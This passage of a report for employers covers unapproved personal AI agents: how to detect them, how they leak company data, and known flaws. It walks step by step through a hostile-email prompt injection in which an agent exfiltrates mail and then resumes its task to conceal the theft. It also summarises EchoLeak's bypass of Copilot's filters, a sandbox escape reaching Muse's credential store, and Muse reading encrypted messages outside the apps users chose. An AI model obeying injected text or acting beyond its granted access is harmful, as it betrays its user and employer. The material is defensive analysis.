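Some headlines give a share of AI tools rather than of people or companies, as in Cawley's (2026) *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT*. If a company's staff use one approved chatbot and nineteen unapproved tools with one user each, 95% of its AI tools lack oversight, even though nearly everyone may be using the approved one.

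Figures from sellers of monitoring tools need particular care. Their customers are not a random sample, because a company that buys monitoring may be larger or more worried than most, or may already have found a problem. The seller also decides what counts, and could say an agent "touched corporate data" whether it read one calendar entry or copied a customer database. The tools can count only the agents they recognise, so the numbers may be too low as well as too high. Snyk, which sells security software for developers, reported in August 2026 that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's real AI footprint, based on customers of its own discovery product.

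Jazz's data do support the view that Muse spread fast. If Jazz tracked the same companies throughout, its choice of customers is unlikely to explain a jump from 6% to 39% in six weeks. Columbus reports Sensor Tower's estimate of 2.5 million Muse downloads in the first 13 days, which also suggests rapid growth, though it includes private use. None of these sources gives the share of staff who have connected a personal agent to their employer's systems, so an employer that wants that figure has to collect it from its own workplace.

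### Where an employer can look

Suppose an employee in finance has connected Muse to the company's Gmail through an OAuth grant, given it an API key for the project tracker, and signed it in to the payroll site. On the company laptop, the employee also runs a small home-made agent, a script that calls a model and carries out commands. No single record would show both agents and all the access Muse has been given.

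The list of OAuth grants is the best place to start. It would show the Gmail connection, with the scopes and the employee's name, even though the agent runs on Meta's computers. But at the many companies that have approved ChatGPT, an administrator may not be able to tell from a ChatGPT entry whether the employee uses the chatbot or a dot, or whether the subscription is private.

The API key for the project tracker won't be on that list, so the employer also has to check each business system's records of new keys. If someone who doesn't write software has a new key, the employer has reason to ask what it is for. People also make keys for spreadsheets and reporting tools, so a new key doesn't prove that someone is using an agent.

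For the payroll site, the evidence is in the sign-in log. SpaceXAI's administrator guide for Grok Bot, published under the name xAI, explains that a bot has no identity of its own and acts as the person who signed in. It compares signing in from the bot's cloud computer, through the employer's own login service, to enrolling a new laptop. The guide covers managed bots, but a private bot would presumably leave a similar record of a known employee signing in from an unknown computer.

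Internet addresses can help confirm which agent an employee is using. According to xAI, all Grok Bot computers use shared, fixed ranges of addresses, which customers can get from their account team. An administrator with these ranges can search for them in the sign-in logs of every company system. A match would point to Grok Bot but wouldn't show whose subscription it was, since private and company-provided bots may share the addresses. An employer that isn't an xAI customer may find the ranges hard to get, and it would also need the address ranges for every other vendor's agents.

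Network logs would contain little about Muse because its requests to Gmail travel from Meta's computers to Google's without crossing the employer's network. The logs might record an employee opening Muse in an office browser, but not using the phone app on a mobile connection.

Traffic logs are more useful for finding home-made agents, which have to contact a model somewhere. Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps compares traffic with a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications. Canale and Soulis describe the limits of this approach. It can't discover a service missing from the catalogue, and it records a connection but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and a home-made agent that use the same model provider look the same. Laptops are often outside the office network, and an agent whose model runs on the laptop may send nothing out.

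In research, a method called AgentPrint identified which agent had produced a recording of encrypted traffic, scoring 0.866 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But an employer would need network recording equipment and a trained model, and would get a probability rather than the name of a program or a user.

Software inventories list what is installed on each company computer. They would include a desktop agent such as Claude Desktop but not the finance employee's script, which has no installer. A feature of Microsoft Defender for Endpoint goes further by detecting specific local agents, including OpenClaw, while they run. It reports the user and device for each, but its list of agents doesn't include home-made ones either.

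The table shows how these searches would typically fare with different agents.

| Where to look | Vendor-hosted, OAuth grant | Vendor-hosted, API key | Vendor-hosted, signed in to a website | Well-known local agent | Home-made local agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth grants | Yes, under the app's name | No | No | Only if it uses a grant | Only if it uses a grant |
| API-key records | No | The key, but often not the agent | No | The key, if the company's system issued it | The key, if the company's system issued it |
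| Sign-in and audit logs | Usually, with the app's ID | Activity under the employee's name | A sign-in from an unfamiliar computer | Looks like the employee | Looks like the employee |
| Network logs | At most, visits to the agent's website | At most, visits to the agent's website | At most, visits to the agent's website | Often, if the laptop uses the company network | Sometimes, but not which program |
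| Software inventory | No | No | No | Yes, if installed | No |
| Regular scan of the computer | No | No | No | Usually | Sometimes, while it runs |

The software inventory can list an agentic browser or an extension, so it is more useful than the logs for finding an agent in the employee's own browser.

### Why behaviour alone does not identify an agent

Home-made agents have no product name to search for, so employers might look for typical agent behavior instead. An agent stays connected to a remote service and runs commands on the computer between exchanges with it. Security software has long used this kind of pattern to catch unknown malware.

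Canale and Soulis argue that employers can't detect agents by looking for programs that download files over an encrypted connection and run commands, because ordinary programs do this too. Examples include the programs that install software packages for programmers and the scripts that administrators use to automate tasks.

They call two running programs "behavioural twins" if both start the same other programs and open the same number of connections at the same times, but differ in identity, such as the name of the software or of the service it contacts. A detector that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both twins, so it must give the same result for both. If one is an agent and the other is not, the detector must either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about its twin.

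An ordinary automation script can behave just like an AI agent. For example, if a script contacts Anthropic's model service every five seconds and passes commands to the computer, changing the address to that of a public index of Python packages removes the AI but leaves the behaviour the same.

The argument is sound but narrow, because real agents and automation rarely behave exactly alike. A language model sends its answer in a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the answer ends. A detector that used this timing might distinguish many agents from ordinary scripts. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this, but they tested only simple rules based on connections and the programs that a process starts.

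Their own program, Agent Detector, combines behaviour with identity. It is free, open-source software for Windows, and it works roughly as follows:

1. It lists the running programs and the internet addresses they are connected to.
2. It checks the addresses against a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. Some providers, such as Anthropic, have address ranges of their own. For others, the program consults the DNS cache, a short-lived record in which Windows stores the names it has recently looked up and their addresses.
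3. If a program is connected to an AI service, it checks whether that program has also started a command shell, which is how many agents act on a computer. A program that does both is a probable agent.
4. It adds evidence that remains when nothing is running, such as installed software, settings for MCP servers and traces of recent use. A list of 39 known tools helps here.

The scan runs every hour and takes about 154 milliseconds. It doesn't read prompts or documents, and it shows the user a notice to acknowledge instead of blocking an agent.

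### How the detector did on the test bench

To test Agent Detector, Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents, which were scripts that contacted real AI services or a simulated one. The scripts used invalid keys, so no model answered, but they left the same traces on the computer as an agent would. They also tested three AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as an MCP server running alone, and nine harmless workloads: three behavioural twins, five ordinary programming jobs, and a script that had inherited a setting for an AI service but didn't use it. Each test lasted about half a minute, and Agent Detector scanned three times in that period. They repeated everything five times on one workstation with ordinary user rights, and then again with administrator rights.

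For comparison they ran three simpler detectors. These are the results with ordinary user rights, counting what each detector flagged in most of the five runs:

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | False alarms (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 1 |
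| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as predicted, but they also flagged an ordinary package installation. The broader rule also flagged the researcher's code editor and part of Windows. Matching known names found none of the synthetic agents because they had no product names, but it did find the commercial tools on the workstation.

Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights it found only 11. With so few cases, the true detection rate for agents like these could be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. More seriously, the researchers had corrected the program after earlier versions failed on the same test bench. One version had raised a false alarm about the script with the inherited setting, and the next had missed every agent whose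 provider shares its internet addresses with other companies. The final version's success on those cases shows that the corrections work, but not how well the program would do on an untested computer.

The researchers also compared the program's output with a separate list of the AI tools on the workstation. All nine entries matched, including three for tools that were no longer there and one for a tool that had never been installed. The check was useful but limited, because both lists drew on the same kinds of evidence. The program also marked as active two background services that run whether or not anyone is using an agent, so a company that counted every active entry as a user would overcount.

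### Agents that come and go

The test conditions were also favourable because the first scan ran seconds after an agent started, whereas in a company the next scan could be almost an hour away.

This matters most for agents whose provider uses a content delivery network, which serves many unrelated websites from the same addresses. Canale and Soulis's program can attribute such a connection only while the provider's name is still in the DNS cache. They tested agents from four providers, running each three times for six minutes. The agents stayed connected throughout all 12 runs, but after 295 seconds the program could no longer attribute any of the connections. It could attribute OpenAI connections for at most 55 seconds. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that opens one connection and keeps it open.

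Other agents connect only now and then. The researchers ran one that called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. They scanned it 40 times at random moments, and the program reported it in 15 of those scans.

In principle, repeated scans are more likely to find the agent than a single scan. If each scan has a one-in-three chance of catching it and the scans are independent, the chance that six scans all miss it is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. An employer that scanned hourly would probably find it within a working day.

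The one-in-three figure assumes that the agent is working during the scan and that its provider, like Anthropic, has dedicated addresses. An agent that is busy for only one hour of the day gives the scanner one chance to detect it rather than six. If the provider is on a shared network, the scanner would need to catch the connection and a shell at the same moment, which happened in only 4 of the 40 scans. At that rate, six scans would miss the agent about 53% of the time.

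Independence is also doubtful, because scans and agents both run on schedules. Agent Detector scans two minutes after the user logs on and every hour after that, so if an employee logs on at 8:28, it scans at half past every hour. Every scan would miss an agent that starts on the hour and finishes in five minutes. In bench tests, Agent Detector caught the intermittent agent in three of the five runs with ordinary rights and in none with administrator rights, a difference the researchers traced to timing rather than to the rights.

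Continuous recording would avoid this problem. Microsoft's Sysmon tool, for example, can log each program as it starts, each connection it opens and each domain name it looks up. A rule could then flag any program that looked up an AI service and started a shell, even if it ran for only five seconds, which was too short for Agent Detector to catch in one of the tests. However, continuous recording produces a large volume of logs to store and search, and the law limits how closely an employer may watch its staff. Canale and Soulis didn't test this approach.

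Any catalogue also needs constant updating. OpenClaw became popular after the researchers had designed theirs, and it has no entry yet, so only the general rules can detect it. Canale and Soulis designed the program for well-meaning staff, and concede that a determined user with administrator rights on the laptop can hide an agent from any such detector.

For many employers, Agent Detector's largest gap is that it doesn't cover vendor-hosted agents. Even a perfect scan of every company laptop would miss a Muse agent that an employee set up on a private phone and connected to work email. Agent Detector would also miss the Mac app, because it runs only on Windows. An employer worried mainly about Muse, dots and Grok Bot should search its OAuth grants and sign-in logs before it spends money on scanning laptops.

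### How fast unapproved tools could multiply

An employer might be tempted to search once and consider the job done. Canale and Soulis give a reason to keep searching, which is that agents also create tools. An agent may write a script, schedule an automation or set up an MCP server, and some of these can call a model and create more tools in turn. The researchers call all of them artifacts, and describe their number with a simple model:

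X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

X(t) is the number of unapproved artifacts in month *t*, and δ is the share that the company removes or people stop using each month. A fraction φ of the artifacts are agentic, and each of those creates σ new ones a month, so σφ is the reproduction rate. The last term is the number of artifacts employees add each month, where A(t) is the number of employees using unapproved agents and ρ is the number of artifacts each employee creates with them.

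Suppose a company has 1,000 artifacts, a monthly reproduction rate of 0.10 and a monthly retirement rate of 0.05. In one month the artifacts produce 100 more and 50 disappear, leaving 1,050. At that growth rate of 5% a month, the number doubles in a little over 14 months, even if no employee adds any.

If the company raises the retirement rate to 0.15, then for every 1,000 existing artifacts, 150 disappear and 100 appear each month, so the existing stock shrinks by 5% a month. But staff keep adding to it. With the researchers' value of half a new artifact per employee per month, the total settles at 0.5 divided by 0.05, or ten per employee. Finding and removing tools would therefore stop the growth, but the total would still be ten times the level in the researchers' version of shadow IT without agents.

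Canale and Soulis chose these numbers to show how the model behaves and did not fit them to any company. They know of no measurement of σ, the rate at which artifacts create others without a person involved, and they don't claim that any organisation has reached the point of exponential growth. Their evidence is indirect. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of MCP tool use. So agents are acting more, but this doesn't show that the artifacts they build create others. The model also leaves out ordinary limits, such as how many invoice trackers a finance team needs.

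The role of retirement in the model doesn't depend on the numbers. A company can't remove a tool it hasn't found, and some tools are in places it can't search. If a salesperson built a deal tracker inside a private Muse account, as VentureBeat did in its test, the employer might find and revoke the grant that connects Muse to the company's spreadsheets, but the tracker and any customer data already in it would still be in the salesperson's account.

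## How company data leaks through personal agents

When a salesperson tracks deals in a personal agent, customer data leaves the company even if nobody breaks in or manipulates the agent. Personal agents can leak data in several ordinary ways. The vendor keeps what the agent reads, under consumer terms, and the agent saves some of it in its memory. If a user shares a chat by link, strangers may find it. A flaw in the product can expose the data, or the employee can change jobs and keep the account. The employer often has no way to notice the leak and can rarely get the data back.

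According to Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026), 65% of organisations surveyed by the security company Kiteworks said they had discovered staff using unapproved AI tools with sensitive company data. Of those, 31%, or about a fifth of all the organisations surveyed, had found personnel data going through the tools. Kiteworks sells data protection, and its question covered chatbots as well as agents. A single discovery was presumably enough for an organisation to count towards the 65%.

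### What the vendor may do with the data

An agent sends its vendor far more text than most people would paste into a chatbot. An agent that follows up with 40 late payers a week and opens five emails about each would send the vendor 200 emails a week, or more than 10,000 a year, including many irrelevant ones. The employee's contract with the vendor determines how long the vendor may keep that text and whether it may train models on it.

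Vendors usually protect business customers' data more strictly than consumers' data. In 2025 OpenAI could train its models on conversations from a personal ChatGPT account unless the user switched this off, but by default it did not train on data from its business plans. It normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, and ChatGPT Enterprise administrators could set how long to keep their company's chats.

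In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms and asked users of its personal plans whether it could train on their chats. It said it would keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed and for 30 days otherwise. Its business plans were exempt. An employee who clicked "Accept" could therefore have extended the storage of a draft contract from 30 days to up to five years without the employer being notified. Such terms change often, so an employer should check the current version for each product its staff use.

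A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. For several months in 2025, a US court required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as part of a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order covered personal accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise.

For most companies, the vendor's stored copy of a document is a bigger worry than a model trained on it. Deleting the document won't remove its influence on the model, but the model is unlikely to repeat an invoice that appeared once in its training data. An intruder could steal the stored copy, or a court could order the vendor to hand it over. The employer can't inspect that copy or order its deletion, because the employee is the vendor's customer.

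### What stays in the agent's memory

Many agents save notes about their users so that users don't have to repeat themselves. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) warns that Muse's memory can hold information about a user's friends, family and contacts, including people who have never used Muse. At work, those contacts would be colleagues and customers.

After a few weeks of sending payment reminders, an agent might have a note that one customer is short of cash until March and that the customer's finance director is on leave. The two facts may have come from different emails. If the employer searched for copies of its documents, it wouldn't find the note, because the agent wrote it in new words. Revoking the agent's access to the mailbox would stop it from reading more email but wouldn't delete the note.

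The employee can usually view and delete such notes, so the employer has to rely on the employee's cooperation. Memory also gives attackers something to steal, even when an agent isn't connected to company systems. In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison includes Claude's memories of past chats in the private data an attacker could try to extract through a hostile web page.

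### Early security flaws in Muse

Researchers and journalists have reported a series of flaws in Muse since its launch. Many people have reason to look for flaws, because Muse has had more than 10 million downloads and Meta offers researchers up to $300,000 for the most serious kind. These reports therefore don't show that Muse is less secure than dots or Grok Bot.

Meta's own engineers found some of the worst flaws in Muse before it launched. They included "VM escapes", which let someone break out of an agent's virtual machine into the system underneath. At least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). Meta began urgent repairs on August 27 and launched Muse less than two weeks later. An internal post said the work took a "handful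 of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after customers started connecting their accounts.

An anonymous Meta source told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections", and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one person's account of colleagues' opinions. The documents and internal posts Koebler saw are better evidence that the flaws existed. Meta found them before any customer's data were at risk.

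The first flaw an outsider made public was in the Mac app. On September 21, 2026, the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already running on a Mac could take over the user's Muse session. The app sent dictated speech to a server for transcription, and an undocumented setting held that server's address. Malware could replace the address with its own and capture the token that controls the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

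Meta removed the setting within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix. Meta's David Singleton stressed that nobody could use the flaw remotely. According to Columbus, Wardle replied that a scammer could trick a user into pasting in a command that installs the malware. Columbus mentions no attacks on real users. Malware on a work laptop is always serious, but through Muse it might also have reached accounts that the employee never opened on that laptop.

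Later that week, The Information reported that an outside researcher had found a flaw in the cloud part of Muse that could let an attacker get into a user's virtual machine, which holds data including emails and files. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) adds that Meta first rated the incident at the third-highest of its five severity levels and was making the safety warning in the app clearer. The report doesn't explain how the flaw worked or whether anyone had misused it, so an employer couldn't tell from it whether to treat emails that staff had let Muse access as exposed.

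### How strangers found shared chats

In October the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 shared Muse conversations without breaking into anything. When a user shared a conversation, Muse created a page that anyone with the link could open, even without an account. According to Human Resources Director, Meta states on its help page that the links don't expire.

Muse put the conversation's title and a random code at the start of the web address. Claroc's invented example begins "home-sale-budget-9f21c8a3". If each of the code's eight characters can be a digit or a letter from a to f, every title has 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes, so guessing one isn't practical.

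However, before a browser can open a page, it has to look up the site's numerical address by sending out the site's full name. Commercial archives collect these lookups to help investigators trace phishing sites. Because Muse had made the title and code part of the site's name, both ended up in these archives as soon as a recipient opened the link. Claroc got its list with a single search. If Meta had put the code after the first slash, as many services do, the lookup would not have included it.

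Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages. Most were harmless, such as offers from small businesses and event calendars. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026), from a German site about AI, lists six that were not:

- a company's vacation calendar for the year, with employees' names
- a marketing firm's revenue analysis for its chief executive
- a small-business owner's loan application
- a to-do list with a bank's fraud warning and part of an account number
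- a property investor's performance record, with addresses
- notes for a confidential call with a recruiter, including the time and the contact's name

A fraudster could use the vacation calendar to impersonate an employee who was away and unable to answer a colleague's question. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that details of people's income were also exposed.

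Claroc told Meta about the problem on October 8 and published its findings ten days later. On October 20, after press enquiries, Meta said it had paused the feature, and a check of 40 previously working links found that none still opened. Claroc has no evidence that anyone misused the pages. Meta's server records might show who opened them, but not who searched an archive and only read the titles.

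An employer could have discovered this leak without Meta's help by searching the lookup archives for the addresses of the AI tools its staff use, as Claroc recommends. The search would find a page with the company's name in its title, but probably not one titled "Q3 revenue". Meta can close the pages, but their titles remain in the archives, and nobody can recall copies that visitors saved.

Shared chats have become public in other ways. In 2025 the Meta AI app displayed shared conversations in a public feed, often without users realising, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025). In July 2026 shared chats from Anthropic's Claude appeared in Google search results because someone had posted the links on public pages. An employee sharing part of a chat with a colleague should therefore copy it into a company document rather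 than send a link.

### One web page and the credential store

On November 20 another security firm, NebuSec, published an attack that bypassed the main protections in Muse's cloud design. These protections are supposed to keep the agent away from the stored credentials and from Sentinel, the program that checks the agent's requests.

In NebuSec's demonstration, Muse opened a malicious web page that sent the user's conversation history and stored memories to an outside server. The page could also change this data, and Muse didn't require the user's approval for either action. The researchers then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in the Linux kernel, the core of the machine's operating system, to take full control of the machine. This gave them access to the credential store, the user's files and Sentinel, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers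 Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). They didn't get into other users' machines or the underlying server.

NebuSec's attack is evidence that the protections around the agent were weaker than Meta's description suggested, at least until the repair. They did slow the attack, since the researchers had to exploit several flaws to reach the credentials.

NebuSec says that Muse's team fixed every flaw before publication, but Meta hasn't publicly confirmed this. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026), a November follow-up to its article on the share links, reports NebuSec's statement that no real users were affected. The Hacker News notes that NebuSec didn't address in its write-up whether anyone had accessed user data before the fixes. The two reports are consistent if NebuSec meant only that its own laboratory test affected no real users.

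If a thief had used this attack on an employee who had connected a work mailbox, the employer's best chance of noticing would have been its own mail logs. While the thief worked through Muse, the logs would have shown ordinary requests from an app that the employee had approved. The requests might have looked unusual only once the thief used the token from another computer, as in the Vercel breach. The employer could then have revoked the app's access, but could not have recovered messages that the thief had already copied.

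### Private messages in an agent used for work

Data can also leak from an employee's private life into work. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation published in November 2026, describes more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse, many of them from a feedback group for Meta's staff. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she had not given Muse access to other apps.

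Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to reproduce Muse's access to the messages. On an Android phone, Muse read them through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools, which are designed to help people with disabilities use their computers. Both methods bypassed the "Connector" feature, which is meant to let users choose the apps Muse can reach.

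Meta and its employees disagree about whether users had consented. One employee found that Muse had notification access by default. In *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), a spokesperson says that Android users have to opt in and Mac users have to confirm the permissions twice. The tests suggest that these accounts can be reconciled, since people may have granted a broad permission during setup without expecting Muse to use it to read encrypted messages.

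If such a reminder appears while an employee is sharing their screen, colleagues may learn about an illness or a family dispute. The employer may also receive personal information it never wanted, for instance if the agent adds a detail from a private message to a work document.

The same permissions could expose company data. Reuters tested Signal, but notifications from a work chat app on the same phone may be just as readable, and on a Mac a screenshot can include any open document. Muse would then have company data without an OAuth grant, an API key or a new login. The company's business systems would record nothing unusual, because the employee's own app fetched the message. Muse could therefore have read company messages even if the employer finds no Muse grant in its records.

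Other posts raised the more alarming possibility that Muse was mixing up its users' data. One employee, who normally discussed fishing weather with Muse, received two bank balances unprompted. He had never mentioned his bank accounts to it and feared that the balances belonged to someone else. If they did, Muse might also show a company's sales figures to a stranger.

According to Ma, a member of Meta's AI team said that built-in prompts meant to keep users engaged between sessions had led the model to invent things. Ma writes that the random messages were confirmed as hallucinations. Paul more cautiously reports that Meta attributed many of the messages to hallucination, but that Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real. The recipient can't tell either, since an invented balance looks like a real one. Meta could compare the figures with the data in other users' machines,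 but an employer can't.

Meta also told Ma that its staff have different versions of Muse from the public, so their posts don't reliably show how often customers see such messages. The Signal tests are stronger evidence because people outside Meta reproduced the behaviour.

### When the employee leaves

When someone resigns, the IT department normally closes their work accounts, which should also end an agent's access through them. But an API key may keep working if it belongs to a project or the whole company rather than to one person, and it may never appear on the list of things to cancel.

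Ofer Klein, chief executive of Reco, which sells security software for agents, calls agents that nobody looks after any more "orphaned". Klein says in The Next Web's *Shadow AI is already inside your company* that Reco commonly finds them when it first examines a customer's systems. The article gives the example of an employee who connects an agent for a three-month project and moves to another department six months later, while the agent keeps its access. Closing the accounts of people who leave the company wouldn't remove that access, because this employee still works there.

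Unlike most orphaned software, a personal agent still has an owner, who now works somewhere else. Suppose a salesperson joins a competitor and keeps the same Muse account. It may still contain the deal tracker, months of chats, and notes on which customers were unhappy with their prices. If the salesperson asks Muse for a list of promising prospects in the new job, it could draw on those notes, even if the salesperson has forgotten them.

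A departing employee's personal agent can hold company data even without the large download that companies often look for before someone leaves. The agent may have collected the data over a year, a few emails at a time, as part of its normal work. The employer can ask the employee to disconnect the agent and delete its work-related chats, files and memories, but it can't check that the employee has done so. The request is more useful if it names the services involved, so the employer should review the employee's access grants and keys before closing the accounts. Trade-secret law may help later if the employer learns what the person kept.

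### What breach studies say about cost

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* report for 2025 covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. One in five had experienced a breach involving shadow AI. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none, The Next Web reports.

This difference is a correlation, and the size of the organisations could explain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach costs $5.5 million at a large company and $3.5 million at a small one, and that shadow AI adds nothing. If two-thirds of the companies with a lot of shadow AI are large, but only one-third of the others are, the two groups' averages are about $4.83 million and $4.17 million, a gap of about $670,000. IBM's analysts may have allowed for some such differences, but a comparison of averages can't rule out this kind of explanation.

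Weak security in general could have the same effect. A company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to notice an intruder, which makes any breach more expensive. The cause could also run the other way, because a costly breach leads to a thorough investigation, which finds more shadow AI.

The figure compares the cost of breaches at two groups of companies, whatever caused each breach, so it isn't the cost of a leak through an AI tool. Every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach, so the comparison doesn't show whether shadow AI makes one more likely. The report also came out more than a year before Muse, so it mostly reflects chatbots and other AI tools rather than consumer agents with standing access to a mailbox.

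An employer therefore can't multiply $670,000 by the number of agents it has found, but it can make a rougher, more relevant estimate by checking what each agent can reach. The Next Web suggests starting with agents that work with customer information, source code, financial processes, live systems or outside communication. By that test, an agent that can read 30,000 messages in a finance mailbox deserves attention long before one that can open a single spreadsheet.

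## Prompt injection through email, documents and other workplace content

Anyone who knows an employee's work email address can send text to an agent that reads the employee's mail. In a prompt injection attack, the sender hides instructions in that text, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The sender doesn't need a password or a stolen token, because the agent already has access to the mailbox and to everything else the employee has connected to it.

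### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

At each step, the model reads text that combines the vendor's standing instructions, the employee's request and the results of earlier tool use, such as emails from a search. It processes all of this text in the same way to predict what comes next.

Markers in the text show where the employee's request ends and an email begins, and vendors train their models to give the employee's words more weight. This training produces a strong tendency, not a guarantee. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by strictly separating commands from data. They can send a database a command with a gap for the customer's name, and the database will treat whatever goes into the gap as a name, even if it looks like a command. Language models have no such separation, and according to SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned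 for this reason that developers may never fully solve prompt injection within the model itself.

Much office email consists of requests, so an agent can't ignore all of them. A customer might ask for another copy of an invoice to be sent to a new address, and the employee may well want the agent to send it, but a fraudster could write the same message. To treat the two messages differently, the agent has to judge what the employee would want, often without knowing much about the customer.

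Some developers give the model a rule to guard against prompt injection. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) prints the rule from the company's own agent software, which lets content from tools supply values for the next step, such as a file's location, but not new instructions. The rule would cover an email that tells the agent to forward the mailbox. It is less help with a fraudulent email that says a supplier's bank account has changed, because an account number is also a value, and the agent could copy it into a payment form without breaking the rule.

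### One hostile email, from inbox to data loss

Suppose the finance employee's agent can search the mailbox, send mail and open web pages, and that it reminds late payers every Monday. An attack might go like this:

1. On Thursday, an attacker sends the employee an ordinary-looking query about an overdue invoice. The email also contains a passage that people can't see on the screen but that software can read. The employee glances at the query and moves on.
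2. On Monday, the agent searches the mailbox for messages about overdue invoices. The query is among the results, so the model receives its full text, including the hidden passage.
3. The passage poses as a note from the employee and asks for recent messages about bank details before any reminders go out. The model treats this as part of the task and requests a second search.
4. The software runs the search with the employee's valid token. In the mail service's records, it looks like any other search by an app that the employee approved.
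5. The model requests an email to an outside address with the results attached. Or it requests a web page whose address contains the stolen text, and the attacker's server records that address.
6. The agent goes back to the reminders and reports on them as usual.

The last step makes the theft hard to notice. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls an attack covert if it succeeds and leaves no visible trace in the agent's final answer. In its tests, covert success depended on whether the agent returned to the user's task after following the injected instruction. An attack the researchers designed to make the agent return to the task produced the most covert successes across four models. They tested only single requests, so a user might still notice an attack during a longer conversation. An employee who reads only Monday's report would have little chance of noticing the theft, but the extra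 message might appear in the mailbox's "sent" folder or in the agent's record of its actions.

The attacker also doesn't have to choose a victim. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published in September 2026, Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

### The three conditions for data theft

Such thefts are possible when an agent has access to private data, reads content from outsiders, and can send data out, a combination Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta." If the finance agent had lacked any one of these, the attacker could not have used the email above to steal anything.

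Ordinary office work gives an agent all three. Full access to a single mailbox is enough, since it stores private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send mail to anyone. Outside content also arrives in job applications, support tickets, suppliers' documents, calendar invitations and web pages. Data can leave through a web form, a shared file or an invitation to an outsider. An image can also carry data out without anyone clicking, because a program that loads the image sends its address, which can contain the data, to the server that hosts it.

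With a personal agent, the conditions for a prompt injection attack can come from different parts of the employee's life. An employee might connect a private mailbox and the company's file storage to the same Muse account. A hostile email in the private mailbox could then make the agent fetch a customer list from the company's storage and send it out through that mailbox. The company's mail filter would never handle the hostile email, and the company's records would show only that an approved app opened a file.

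The three conditions apply to data theft, but an attacker who wants the agent to delete files, make a payment or give the employee false information doesn't need to get any data out. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested 3,000 injections in documents for industrial tasks such as procurement, customs classification and quality inspection, and 65.1% of them worked. Attempts to falsify the result had the highest success rate in every task, from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. A supplier could use this method to make a poor product look better to an agent that compares offers, even if the agent can't send email.

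### EchoLeak and the attacks that followed

The best-documented case involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, a company-provided assistant that searches an employee's mail and files for relevant passages before answering a question. In January 2025 the research team Aim Labs told Microsoft that an attacker could use this search against the employee by sending a single email. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak.

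Willison explains that in earlier attacks of this kind, hidden instructions caused the assistant to put private data into the address of a link, and the attacker's server received the data when the user clicked. The EchoLeak attack needed no click. Microsoft's protections against such attacks included a classifier that looks for injected instructions and a feature that removes suspicious links. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past both by chaining several bypasses.

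Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft finished patching the EchoLeak flaw in May 2025, about four months after the warning. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 but no evidence of malicious use, so EchoLeak was a demonstration rather than a known attack. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything, according to Information Security Buzz. Customers could also read a public advisory about a product they knew they had, but an employer whose staff use a personal agent may not know that an advisory about that agent is relevant.

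By autumn 2026 criminals were trying indirect prompt injection. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that they were developing tools for it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in October the email security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

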